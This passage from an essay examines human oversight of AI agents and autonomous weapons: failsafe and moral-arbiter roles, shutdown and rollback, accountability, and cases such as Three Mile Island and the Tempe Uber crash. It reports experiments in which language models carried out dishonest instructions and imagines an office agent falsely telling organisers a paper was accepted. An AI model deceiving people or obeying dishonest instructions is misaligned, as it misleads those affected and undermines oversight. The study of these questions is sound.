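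People who use office agents face the same choice, perhaps without realising it. Suppose the research lead boards a flight with no internet access. Her agent is roughly fail-safe if it sends only the replies she has already approved. If it can also block a sender who is trying to trick it into releasing data, it is closer to fail-dangerous. If it keeps answering new messages at its own discretion, it resembles fail-deadly, although the stakes are much lower. A standing veto leads to this last setting by default, unless someone has set the agent to pause when she is out of reach.

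### Why stopping an agent may not make it safe

Under the EU's AI Act, the "stop" button or its equivalent must bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". Halting a system may not be enough to make it safe. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an automatic safety system dropped control rods into the reactor and stopped the chain reaction. But the core was still producing heat, and the water needed to cool it was escaping as steam through a valve that had stuck open. The operators did not discover the open valve until two hours and twenty minutes into the accident. Scharre notes that people who take over from an automated system may have to control it actively for some time before it is safe.

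Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that emergency shutdown and rollback may not work well for AI agents. Someone has to specify in advance which events trigger a kill switch, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. This objection is stronger against automatic switches than against human failsafes, because a person can press "stop" without a list of triggers, just as Petrov could distrust an alarm without a rule that told him to. But the person has to notice the problem in time, and a fast agent may do a lot of harm first.

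Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It requires a clearly defined safe state and actions that can be undone. The research lead can restore her mailbox from yesterday's backup, but any journalist who received the participants' raw data will still have it.

Sometimes it is unclear what a safe state would be. Langer and colleagues report that one Dagstuhl group, discussing software that matches applicants to jobs, found it hard to define a safe state for a system that does not work in real time. Switching off such a system might prevent further unfair rejections, but it would not help the people already rejected. Another group considered a remote overseer responsible for a fleet of self-driving cars, and asked whether a safe state exists for such a car and whether anyone can always enforce it. For example, a car that stops in the middle of a motorway is not safe.

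Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create new problems. Suppose the research lead's agent is moving a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. It has cancelled the old meeting for twelve people but has sent only four of them the new invitation when she halts it. Eight people now think the meeting is off. Letting the agent finish the task first might have been better, but she would have had to know that the task was sound just when she had found a reason to distrust the agent. If the agent has passed some of its work to other agents, she may also have to find and stop those.

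The AI Act does little to resolve these difficulties. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise it for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They also find a gap between the duties of providers, who supply high-risk systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must either build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers to implement, but the Act does not clearly require deployers to implement them.

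Much of the failsafe's work therefore has to happen before the agent starts. Someone needs to work out which actions can be undone, keep the records needed to repair unfinished work, and make sure the stop control works even if the agent ignores instructions. If an action cannot be undone, the failsafe has to catch any mistake before the agent acts. This is a good reason to put an approval gate before the agent sends a confidential file, even if its routine replies need only a standing veto.

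## The moral arbiter's job

The moral arbiter judges whether an act is justified, given what it would do to others. A person holds this job if they could refuse for the sake of someone the act would affect, even when the system is working as intended and the act breaks no rule. They must also have enough time and information to consider refusing.

### A lawful target

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes a mission from his time as a US Army Ranger, early in the war in Afghanistan. His sniper team took up a position at night on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border to watch for Taliban fighters. At sunrise they found that they were in plain view of a village. A girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around them, watching. They later realised that she had been reporting on them by radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The gunfight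 brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do in a similar situation, and thought they might detain a civilian who found them and search for a radio. Nobody mentioned shooting the girl. Yet Scharre says the law of war would have allowed it, because it sets no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting for the enemy. He still thinks it would have been wrong, since she was too young to know better and someone had pressed her into it.

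Scharre adds that a machine programmed to comply with the law of war would have killed the girl. This does not quite follow, because the law permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, as Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey*. A machine that never fired would also comply. Scharre's machine would have killed her only if someone had also told it to attack every target the law allows, and a programmer could easily have added a rule against shooting small children.

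Scharre has a stronger point about the cases nobody thinks of. In a later lecture, covered in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, he asked how anyone would begin to write down in advance the difference between what is legal and what is right. The soldiers did not need a rule against shooting the girl with the goats, or even need to decide against it, because it never occurred to them. A designer who studied only the choices soldiers remember making would miss this kind of restraint.

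### Rules, legality and blame

Applying a rule is a different job from judging whether to apply it. Suppose the research lead has told her agent never to give journalists unpublished results. When she checks its replies for breaches of that rule, she is a failsafe, because she is making sure the agent does what she intended. She acts as a moral arbiter when she decides whether the rule is fair to the people it affects, or whether to make an exception for a journalist who asks about a danger to the study's participants.

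Moral judgment is harder to separate from a legal check. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that telling lawful targets from unlawful ones often takes little more than recognising objects. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends to do, so an attacker only has to recognise the uniform. But the law also forbids attacks that would do civilians disproportionate harm, and applying that rule means weighing lives against a military gain. This weighing is close to Scharre's own example of moral judgment, so a military lawyer who does it is doing part of the moral arbiter's job. Even when the law permits an attack, someone still has to decide whether it should go ahead.

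Taking the blame is also different from making the moral judgment. A head of department may accept responsibility for everything an agent sends without reading any of it, and a member of an ethics committee may judge a difficult case carefully without ever facing consequences. People tend to blame whoever was nearest to the machine, so knowing who was blamed doesn't reliably show who made the judgment.

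### Are three jobs enough?

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out what a person must do for control to count as meaningful. They derive three roles, each from a different part of law or ethics.

- The *fail-safe actor* prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. This role comes from the rules of war that protect civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, they would make some that a person would easily avoid. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have taken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle.
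- The *accountability attractor* makes sure that a court can hold someone responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. This role comes from international criminal law, which punishes individuals.
- The *moral agency enactor* makes sure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. This role comes from respect for human dignity.

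Two of these roles closely match Scharre's failsafe and moral arbiter. The list has no operator because Amoroso and Tamburrini ask what people owe to those a weapon might harm, and a weapon can be effective even when people fail to meet those obligations. They want humans to choose targets by default. States could agree on exceptions, such as giving humans a standing veto instead over defensive systems that shoot down only rockets and shells.

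Amoroso and Tamburrini add the role of accountability attractor, but the accountability they want is better understood as a result of acting as failsafe or moral arbiter under the right conditions than as a further job. In one sense, a person can be accountable without being an operator, failsafe or moral arbiter, as the head of department is. But Amoroso and Tamburrini want courts to be able to hold the person responsible *justly*, which requires knowledge and control. Someone who knows what a weapon is about to do and can prevent it can already act as failsafe or moral arbiter.

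In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine roles that a human might play in an automated decision. Their corrective role, which improves the system's performance, covers work that an operator or a failsafe might do. Their resilience role, which includes acting as an emergency stop, belongs to the failsafe. Someone could conceivably fill each of the other seven without doing any of Scharre's jobs.

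| Role | What it is for | Someone who fills it without doing any of the three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for decisions | A press officer who explains decisions already made |
| Dignitary | Protecting the dignity of those affected | A caseworker who listens to rejected applicants but cannot change the result |
| Accountability | Giving people someone to hold liable | A director who accepts liability for an agent she never sees |
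| Stand-in | Showing that a human was involved | An employee whose name appears on every letter |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | A clerk who holds every order for an hour |
| Warm-body | Preserving human jobs | A worker whose post a union has protected |
| Interface | Connecting users with the system | An assistant who helps customers fill in a form |

The three jobs therefore do not cover every reason for wanting a person around. But most of the people in the table have no influence on whether the system acts well. The clerk has some influence, because an hour's delay gives someone else time to object, but a timer could create the same delay.

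The justificatory and dignitary roles also lose much of their value in these bare forms. Someone whose application has failed probably wants to know the real reasons and to talk to a person who could change the outcome, who would need to be a moral arbiter or at least a failsafe. Scharre's three jobs seem enough to describe how a person's knowledge and judgment can change what a system does. The longer list helps identify what else an organisation hopes to get from having a human there, including things it may not want to admit.

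### The argument from judgment

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that whenever force might be used, a human should "decide afresh" whether to use it. His argument for why the moral arbiter must be human has four steps.

1. Killing someone is permissible only if somebody has judged that this particular killing is justified.
2. To judge this, one has to appreciate the value of the life at stake.
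3. A machine cannot appreciate it.
4. So a human must make the judgment each time.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave an early reason to doubt that this would make war more humane. People often break the laws of war, and he suggested that machines might one day follow them better. Designers could make machines fire less readily, and machines would not act out of fear, anger or frustration. But Arkin also described "daunting problems" in getting machines to distinguish targets reliably.

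Heller goes further, saying that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls negative emotions. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and subject to many biases, and Heller doubts that training can do much about this. He argues that if machines eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, insisting on human judgment will lead to more civilian deaths.

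However, Arkin and Heller are mainly talking about compliance with the law, and according to Scharre, the girl on the mountain was a lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky oppose autonomous weapons even assuming that machines would follow the rules better than humans, because they believe the regulation of warfare depends on people's capacity to do better than the letter of the law requires.

Heller replies that choosing not to kill when killing is lawful can have bad consequences that nobody intended, and that soldiers who are open to compassion are also open to anger and hatred. Scharre's story partly supports him, because the fighters arrived soon after the girl had reported the team's position. But instead of shooting her or letting her go, the soldiers could have protected themselves by detaining her and looking for a radio, which was their own idea for next time.

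Heller also denies that the machine makes a judgment, arguing that it carries out targeting rules that people have chosen, so a human has already decided to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, because whoever activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when. Heller replies that this has long been true of weapons that few people object to. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range, and soldiers have often fired into an area without knowing who was there.

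Schwarz and Renic, two critics of autonomous weapons, responded to Heller's article in a 2025 symposium. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they think these older examples are a poor guide because newer systems use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. A soldier firing into an area may not know who is there, but understands what it means to kill a person.

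A general decision seems to leave more to judge in each case when the possible targets differ more. Scharre notes that a large metal object under the sea is a military submarine and not a hospital or a school, though it might belong to one's own side. Someone who has decided to attack enemy submarines has little left to judge about each one. Over Kosovo, the general decision to destroy the radar may have been sound, but the crew still had good reason to abort when they saw the church. Similarly, the research lead can safely decide once how her agent should confirm meetings, but not how it should answer every student who asks for more time.

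Schwarz and Renic also deny that they idealise people. They know of no critic whose case depends on humans being mostly good in war. They object to giving a machine a role that has rested on human judgment, and say this matters even if the humans are flawed. They add that Heller overrates the machines. One of the accuracy figures he cites, 94.78%, is a Chinese company's result for sorting photographs of consumer goods. Another comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

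In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller accepts that people should be sceptical of corporate claims. He says his argument does not depend on any particular level of accuracy, because he would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complied with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in some air and sea combat, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He argues that his critics must either claim that machines will never do better than soldiers, which evidence could disprove, or reject the comparison altogether and be willing to accept more civilian deaths to keep a human in charge.

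This is a fair challenge, and Schwarz and Renic do not clearly answer it. But Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon, which treats the human purely as a failsafe. Even when the weapon is completely trustworthy, a moral arbiter may be needed to decide whether to use it on this person. Heller could reply that a trustworthy enough machine would make that decision well too. The disagreement would then be about step 3, and whether a machine could ever appreciate what is at stake.

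That step is harder to defend for an office agent than for the weapons these writers had in mind. An agent built on a language model can point out that early publicity might harm a doctoral student, perhaps more reliably than a busy research lead. Whether it appreciates the harm in Heyns's sense is a philosophical question, but the practical questions are whether it would notice the harm without being asked to look, and what it would do if its user told it to go ahead anyway.

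Having a human overseer doesn't guarantee judgment either. Schwarz and Renic describe a military targeting system in which people may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour. At that rate, they have 45 seconds for each. If a person can only press "accept", the argument from judgment gives no reason to value their involvement.

### The argument from responsibility

According to another argument, a human must decide because otherwise nobody may be answerable for a serious wrong.

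1. When someone commits a serious wrong, somebody should answer for it.
2. A person can justly answer for a wrong only if they had enough knowledge and control.
3. A machine cannot answer for anything. Scharre told his Stanford audience that an autonomous weapon is "no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is".
4. If no human decides on the particular act, there will be cases in which nobody had enough knowledge and control.
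5. So a human must decide on the particular act.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks a conscientious commander can avoid the problem by using an autonomous weapon only where it can distinguish permissible killings from impermissible ones. A commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the results. Heller likewise considers the supposed accountability gap "significantly overstated" and sees no significant difference here between autonomous weapons and human soldiers.

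Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often cannot know enough to meet Burri's condition. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about and the outcome would not occur without that order. Both must hold in all relevantly similar situations. On a crowded battlefield, where civilians may appear and other machines may interfere, a commander may be unable to tell which situations are relevantly similar.

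The definition also applies to the research lead. Suppose she tells her agent to clear her backlog by Friday, and it sends a confidential reference to the wrong person. The same order would have been harmless in most other weeks, so she did not control this outcome in Himmelreich's sense. She may still be at fault for giving such an agent access to confidential references, which is roughly Burri's point.

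Amoroso and Tamburrini expect that everyone involved in a wrongful killing would have a defence. The commander could argue that the error was unpredictable, the programmers that they could not test for every battlefield, and the manufacturer that it made only part of the system. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might find nobody guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation would be enough, because compensating victims and punishing wrongdoers serve different purposes. Marta Bo's reply in the symposium, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), also argues that these gaps exist.

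Even if the gaps are real, the argument shows only that somebody needs knowledge and control, not that anyone has to make a moral judgment. A driver who causes a crash by texting is responsible for it without having judged it justified. Strict limits on where and how people may use a system could give them the necessary control without anyone deciding each case. The argument therefore supports careful deployment and good failsafes at least as strongly as it supports moral arbiters.

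A more personal version of this argument is about conscience. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, quotes Scharre's view that "Someone should bear the moral burden of war" and his worry about what sort of people we would become if we handed that burden to machines. Heller doubts that many soldiers feel this burden in a firefight, when most of them are trying to survive. He also sees no reason why someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon could not feel it.

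Alexander, a US Navy officer who writes about moral injury, thinks that people who work closely with autonomous weapons may feel strongly responsible for what the weapons do. Moral injury is lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe to be wrong. He compares these people to a Marine company commander, who feels responsible for what individual Marines do despite being unable to control each of them. His argument is theoretical, and he offers no direct evidence from teams that work with such weapons. If he is right, people who are denied the moral arbiter's job of judging an act may still feel guilty about it.

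### The argument from dignity

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that soldiers must acknowledge even their enemies as persons, and that a decision to kill someone must be compatible with this. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, he says, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die. He finds this deeply disrespectful. Unlike the argument from judgment, this one would apply even if the machine chose exactly the target that a thoughtful soldier would have chosen.

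Burri answers that there is nothing disrespectful about a robot attacking an enemy soldier because of its algorithms, just as a lion is not being inconsiderate when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this argument reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate.

The analogy is also weak because a lion hunts on its own, while a person sends the machine. If somebody released a lion into an enemy camp, we would not accuse the lion of disrespect, but we might well accuse whoever released it. Burri may be right that the machine shows no disrespect, but its user may still show some.

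But this also creates a difficulty for Sparrow. If the user is the one who owes respect, the user may be able to show it by thinking carefully about the people the weapon might kill. Sparrow himself allows that we could see the robot as a tool one person uses to try to kill another. The relationship that matters would then be between the people targeted and the officer who authorises the weapon's release.

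Heller's main objection is that the argument is too broad. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not see its victims as individuals. Most drone strikes, he says, have targeted groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern. If being killed as a "data point" is an affront to dignity, so is much of modern warfare. Some critics would probably accept that conclusion. Schwarz and Renic, for example, think autonomous weapons reproduce old moral problems and often make them worse. If the older practices are wrong, their long use does not justify extending them to autonomous weapons.

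Another version of the argument is based on victims' experience. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites data on drone strikes in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when they fear being killed by a machine. Heller points out that those drones had human pilots, so the data are not evidence that people fear autonomous weapons more than remotely controlled ones. Someone under a falling bomb cannot tell what released it. He adds that some people might prefer a machine because it would be more accurate and would not kill them out of racial or religious hatred.

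Critics of autonomous weapons disagree about how much weight dignity should have against lives. Amoroso and his colleagues have argued that no improvement in the machines' performance could override dignity. Others are less strict. Sparrow accepts that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer civilians than human troops do. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that such weapons cannot act for the right reasons, but say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh this. The less strict view seems more plausible, because it is hard to explain to the families of the 9,000 additional dead why a human should have made the decisions.

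Outside war, relying on human judgment usually sacrifices less, and the stakes are lower. Few people would feel insulted if an agent moved their meeting, but they might if it rejected their job application or their appeal against a failed exam. Very few would want a machine to decide alone when to end a relative's life support. The dignity argument gives the research lead a reason to write some letters herself, even if the agent would have reached the same decision and worded it more gracefully.

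### Two experiments on handing over the choice

These arguments assume that a person who keeps some part in a decision will also feel responsible for it. The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* tested how that feeling changes when an AI system narrows the person's choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos in which a simulated delivery drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. After each video, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out any actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

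Every action in the last round led to a crash, though the participants did not know this. Afterwards they rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. Ratings did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options, so having a choice seemed to matter more than the number of options.

The single-option group also made better and faster decisions in the first nine rounds. This is unsurprising, since the AI always left the correct action available in those rounds. But reducing the options from six to four or two, which still left participants a real choice, brought no significant improvement. Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

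The study measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. In the last round, people with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than people with one, but they still felt more responsible. Their real choices in earlier rounds may have influenced their answers. A company could exploit this effect by giving its overseers a few meaningless options, and the researchers warn designers against doing so. The participants were also working as failsafes. They tried to keep a drone from crashing and did not have to decide whether a flight was justified, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about moral judgment.

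Nils Köbis and colleagues studied something closer to the moral arbiter's job in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more money for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how these participants gave the machine instructions.

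About 95% of people who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write rules stating which number the machine should report for each roll. Only 12–16% were honest among those who just set the machine a goal, by turning a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit". People who picked examples for the machine to learn from fell between the rule-writers and the goal-setters. People cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it to. The pattern also held when people were free to report the rolls themselves instead of delegating.

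In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked people to. But when the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the models carried them out in roughly 60–95% of cases, compared with roughly 25–40% for human agents. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

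The experiments involved die rolls and small sums of money rather than real harm to people, and the models were several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026, which may behave differently. Even so, the results bear on who does the moral arbiter's job. A human assistant can refuse a dishonest instruction, as many of the human agents did. Someone who replaces the assistant with an obedient machine loses that check and becomes the only moral arbiter. The results with the dial suggest that people in this position may avoid the job by keeping their instructions vague.

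The research lead could do this without quite noticing. If she asks her agent to get her a place on a conference panel, it might tell the organisers that a journal has accepted her paper when it is still under review. She never asked the agent to lie, but a lie would serve the goal she set. She can set limits in advance, for example by forbidding the agent to make claims about her work that she has not confirmed. She would then have to type the false claim herself, which the experiments suggest she would be much less likely to do.

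## Arguments for and against giving one person all three jobs

The research lead does all three jobs because nobody else reads her mail. A larger organisation could give them to different people, and there is a reasonable case that it should. The case has three premises, each about a different kind of role interference, in which doing one job makes a person worse at another.

1. *Attention*: the attention a person gives to one job is unavailable for another.
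2. *Independence*: a person who helps to produce a result is a poor independent check on it.
3. *Incentive*: a person who gains from finishing a task has a reason not to stop it.

If the premises are true, someone who does all three jobs will probably do at least one of them worse than if it were their only job. But dividing the jobs has its own drawbacks, and anyone brought in to share them may have the same weaknesses, so the argument doesn't show that an organisation should divide them.

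### How the jobs could interfere

Suppose the research lead spends five minutes rewriting the agent's letter to a funder. At forty replies an hour, the agent sends about three more messages in that time. If one of them has the wrong attachment, she misses it because she is busy being the operator. Even within a single message, she might check the names, dates and attachments so carefully that she never considers whether the reply should go out at all.

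The jobs compete for attention most when they require looking at different things at the same moment. They compete less when the same information serves them all, as it did over Kosovo, where the crew saw the church because they were watching the picture to steer. The attention premise also depends on people relieved of one job giving their spare attention to another, but someone who only has to watch may stop paying attention.

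The independence premise is about what people can see in their own work. Baum and Laux write that someone whose input a process needs is an "actor" within it. Such a person can still oversee the process, but they may have conflicting roles and interests, and they are also at risk of automation bias. Suppose the research lead tells her agent that her co-authors have agreed to discuss the study, when they agreed to discuss it only after publication. She checks the agent's reply against her own faulty memory and finds nothing wrong, whereas a co-author would have caught the mistake at once. But combining the jobs in this way mainly hides errors that she introduced herself. If the agent attaches the participants' raw data, her mistake about what her co-authors agreed to does not make the file any harder to notice.

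Adding a second person does not guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux distinguish two ways people use a system's information. In "complementary" arrangements, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system. For example, a judge who reads a computer's estimate of the risk of reoffending also has the case file and legal training. In "hybrid" arrangements, the person's judgment depends on how the system represents things. Their example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to see patients' risk the way the system represents it. The clinician is outside the process and can overrule the system, but may still share its blind spots.

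An outside checker therefore needs a source of information other than the agent. If the research lead's assistant reviews the agent's work by reading the agent's summary, the assistant will miss whatever the summary leaves out, just as the research lead would.

The research lead illustrates the incentive premise. She wants an empty inbox before her holiday, and halting the agent over one doubtful reply could take up her evening. The moral arbiter's job seems especially vulnerable to such incentives, because she benefits from going ahead while somebody else bears the harm. In the die-roll experiments, people who stood to gain from a lie cheated most when they could delegate the lying to a machine.

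However, a person with only one job can have the same bad incentive. A compliance officer whose bonus depends on a product launch has a reason not to delay it. Someone with all three jobs may have a strong reason to stop the agent, just as pilots have a strong reason to avoid a crash they would be in themselves. An overseer who gets blamed for accidents but no credit for finished work may even stop the agent too often. Dividing the jobs helps only if it changes what each person stands to gain or lose.

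### Why one person might do better

The operator usually knows the situation best. The research lead knows about the telephone call and knows that a doctoral student's thesis depends on the unpublished results. A colleague who screened her outgoing mail would see an accurate and polite reply to a journalist and let it through. In this case, being the operator makes her a better moral arbiter.

This advantage lasts only while the operator does enough of the work to stay familiar with it. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost their feel for the process once the automatic system was running it. Similarly, someone who gave an agent an instruction fifty steps ago may know very little about what it has done since, even if they know exactly what they wanted.

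Dividing the jobs also means handing work from one person to another, which takes time and loses context. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but even this requires understanding the situation well enough to take control safely.

How much a handover slows work depends on the arrangement. If the research lead's assistant must approve every reply, each one waits for the assistant, who may need to ask what it is about. If the assistant has a standing veto instead, replies go out without waiting unless the assistant uses it. Two people can also watch the same system side by side with no handover between them. So handovers are a good reason not to pass each action down a line of specialists, but a weaker reason not to add a second person with a stop button.

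Dividing the jobs can also leave nobody responsible. If the research lead and her assistant each think the other is reading the attachments, they may both let the raw data go out. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to allocate tasks and responsibilities explicitly, which should prevent this misunderstanding. But a problem that nobody has foreseen is harder to allocate. If one colleague checks facts and another checks data protection, the harm to the student may be neither colleague's responsibility.

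Finally, overseers may pay closer attention if they take part in the work. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the marking. The researchers warn that overseeing AI for long periods can be monotonous, stressful or remote from what experts are good at.

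Baum and Laux also think that taking part creates engagement and familiarity, though it somewhat reduces critical distance. This suggests that a failsafe who does some of the operator's work might be a better failsafe. The workshops are only weak evidence for this, because they recorded what people experienced and wanted and did not compare how many errors people caught when they did some of the marking and when they did none.

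### Two remedies when one person must hold two roles

Baum and Laux do not insist on dividing the roles, because sometimes the only plausible overseer is the person already doing the work. The driver of an automated car, for example, has to choose the destination and take over if the automation malfunctions. Putting a second person in every car to watch the driver would be absurd.

The two roles are the constitutive role and the overseer. Anyone the process has to wait for holds the constitutive role. The overseer, which is close to the failsafe, is defined by them as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk substantially. They say that the two roles remain distinct even when one person holds both, and that designers should treat the combination as a problem to mitigate.

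One remedy is independent review at a higher level. The person doing the work still oversees individual decisions in real time, a second person reviews overall patterns, and a third checks compliance with the law and the organisation's rules. Gaube and colleagues describe the same three levels. In the research lead's case, a colleague who never uses the agent could read a sample of its sent mail each month, and the university's data protection officer could check how the agent handles participants' data.

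These reviewers would have the distance that the research lead lacks, and their holidays would not depend on clearing the inbox. But they would usually review the agent's actions after the fact. They could discover that the agent has been turning down students more brusquely than professors and have her correct that, but they could not call back a confidential file that went out three weeks earlier.

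The other remedy is an interface that shows people where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The research lead might decide how to answer an important request before seeing the agent's draft. Or a second model could read the original message, without seeing the first model's work, and propose its own answer. The software would then highlight any differences from the agent's draft, to make it harder for her to approve the draft without scrutiny.

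This works only if the benchmark is independent. Two models with similar training may make the same mistake, and their agreement might reassure her. Many moral questions have no benchmark, although she might at least learn from a disagreement that there is something to think about.

Both remedies mainly address independence. Higher-level review can also help with incentives if the reviewers do not share the frontline worker's reasons for continuing. Neither remedy increases how much attention the research lead can give, and an interface that flags many disagreements will use up some of that attention. Baum and Laux accept that the tension remains even with both remedies in place.

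### The moral crumple zone

Giving one person all three jobs makes it clear whom to blame, but that person may not have had much control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest a complex automated system can take the moral and legal blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, whether by accident or by design.

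One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island accident. As cooling water escaped through a stuck valve, the control room staff concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps that had started automatically. Elish agrees that this made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The staff had to infer it from a different tank, and they got it wrong because that tank stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

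Early news coverage still focused on the staff. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish's concept weakens the argument that combining the jobs ensures that someone is responsible. Three job titles do not give someone the power, knowledge and self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility. But the concept does not show that organisations should divide the jobs, because someone whose only duty is to catch failures is an even more obvious person to blame when one gets through.

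### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main task of the safety driver behind the wheel was to watch the road and the automated system, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), calls the driver the "vehicle operator", but she was there as a failsafe.

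The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent, but it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency just to soften the impact, and relied on the driver to do that.

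She was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. Earlier on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. This time she looked up about a second before the collision and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

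The case shows that giving someone the failsafe's job alone does not ensure that they will do it. But her job had recently grown, which complicates the case. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to monitor the road and one to record notable events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to the driver, who recorded events on a tablet. Uber said this let it run more test cars and the tablet had made recording simpler. The NTSB found that the change still increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

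Her attention was on a television show just before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no alerts or entries at that point. The crash is therefore a poor example of interference between jobs, and the likelier problem was that she had too little to do. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, and adds that they become more complacent as the automation improves.

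Elish opens her article with the crash and notes that the driver might face criminal charges. The driver had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, since she had a clear view, working brakes and probably enough time. She was also breaking a company rule against using phones. It seems fair to blame her for part of what happened, so she may not have been purely a moral crumple zone.

But Uber had made her the final safeguard in a job that people are known to do badly. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars. Tests later suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised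 the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's oversight of testing.

The higher-level review that Baum and Laux recommend is little use if the reviewers aren't watching either. Uber had a version of it. A camera in each car filmed the driver, and managers could watch the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. But they rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's.

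When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again put two people in each car. The one in the driver's seat only monitored the road and took over when necessary, while the other recorded events and acted as a second monitor. The NTSB regards the second person as an extra safeguard who also reminds the driver of her duties.

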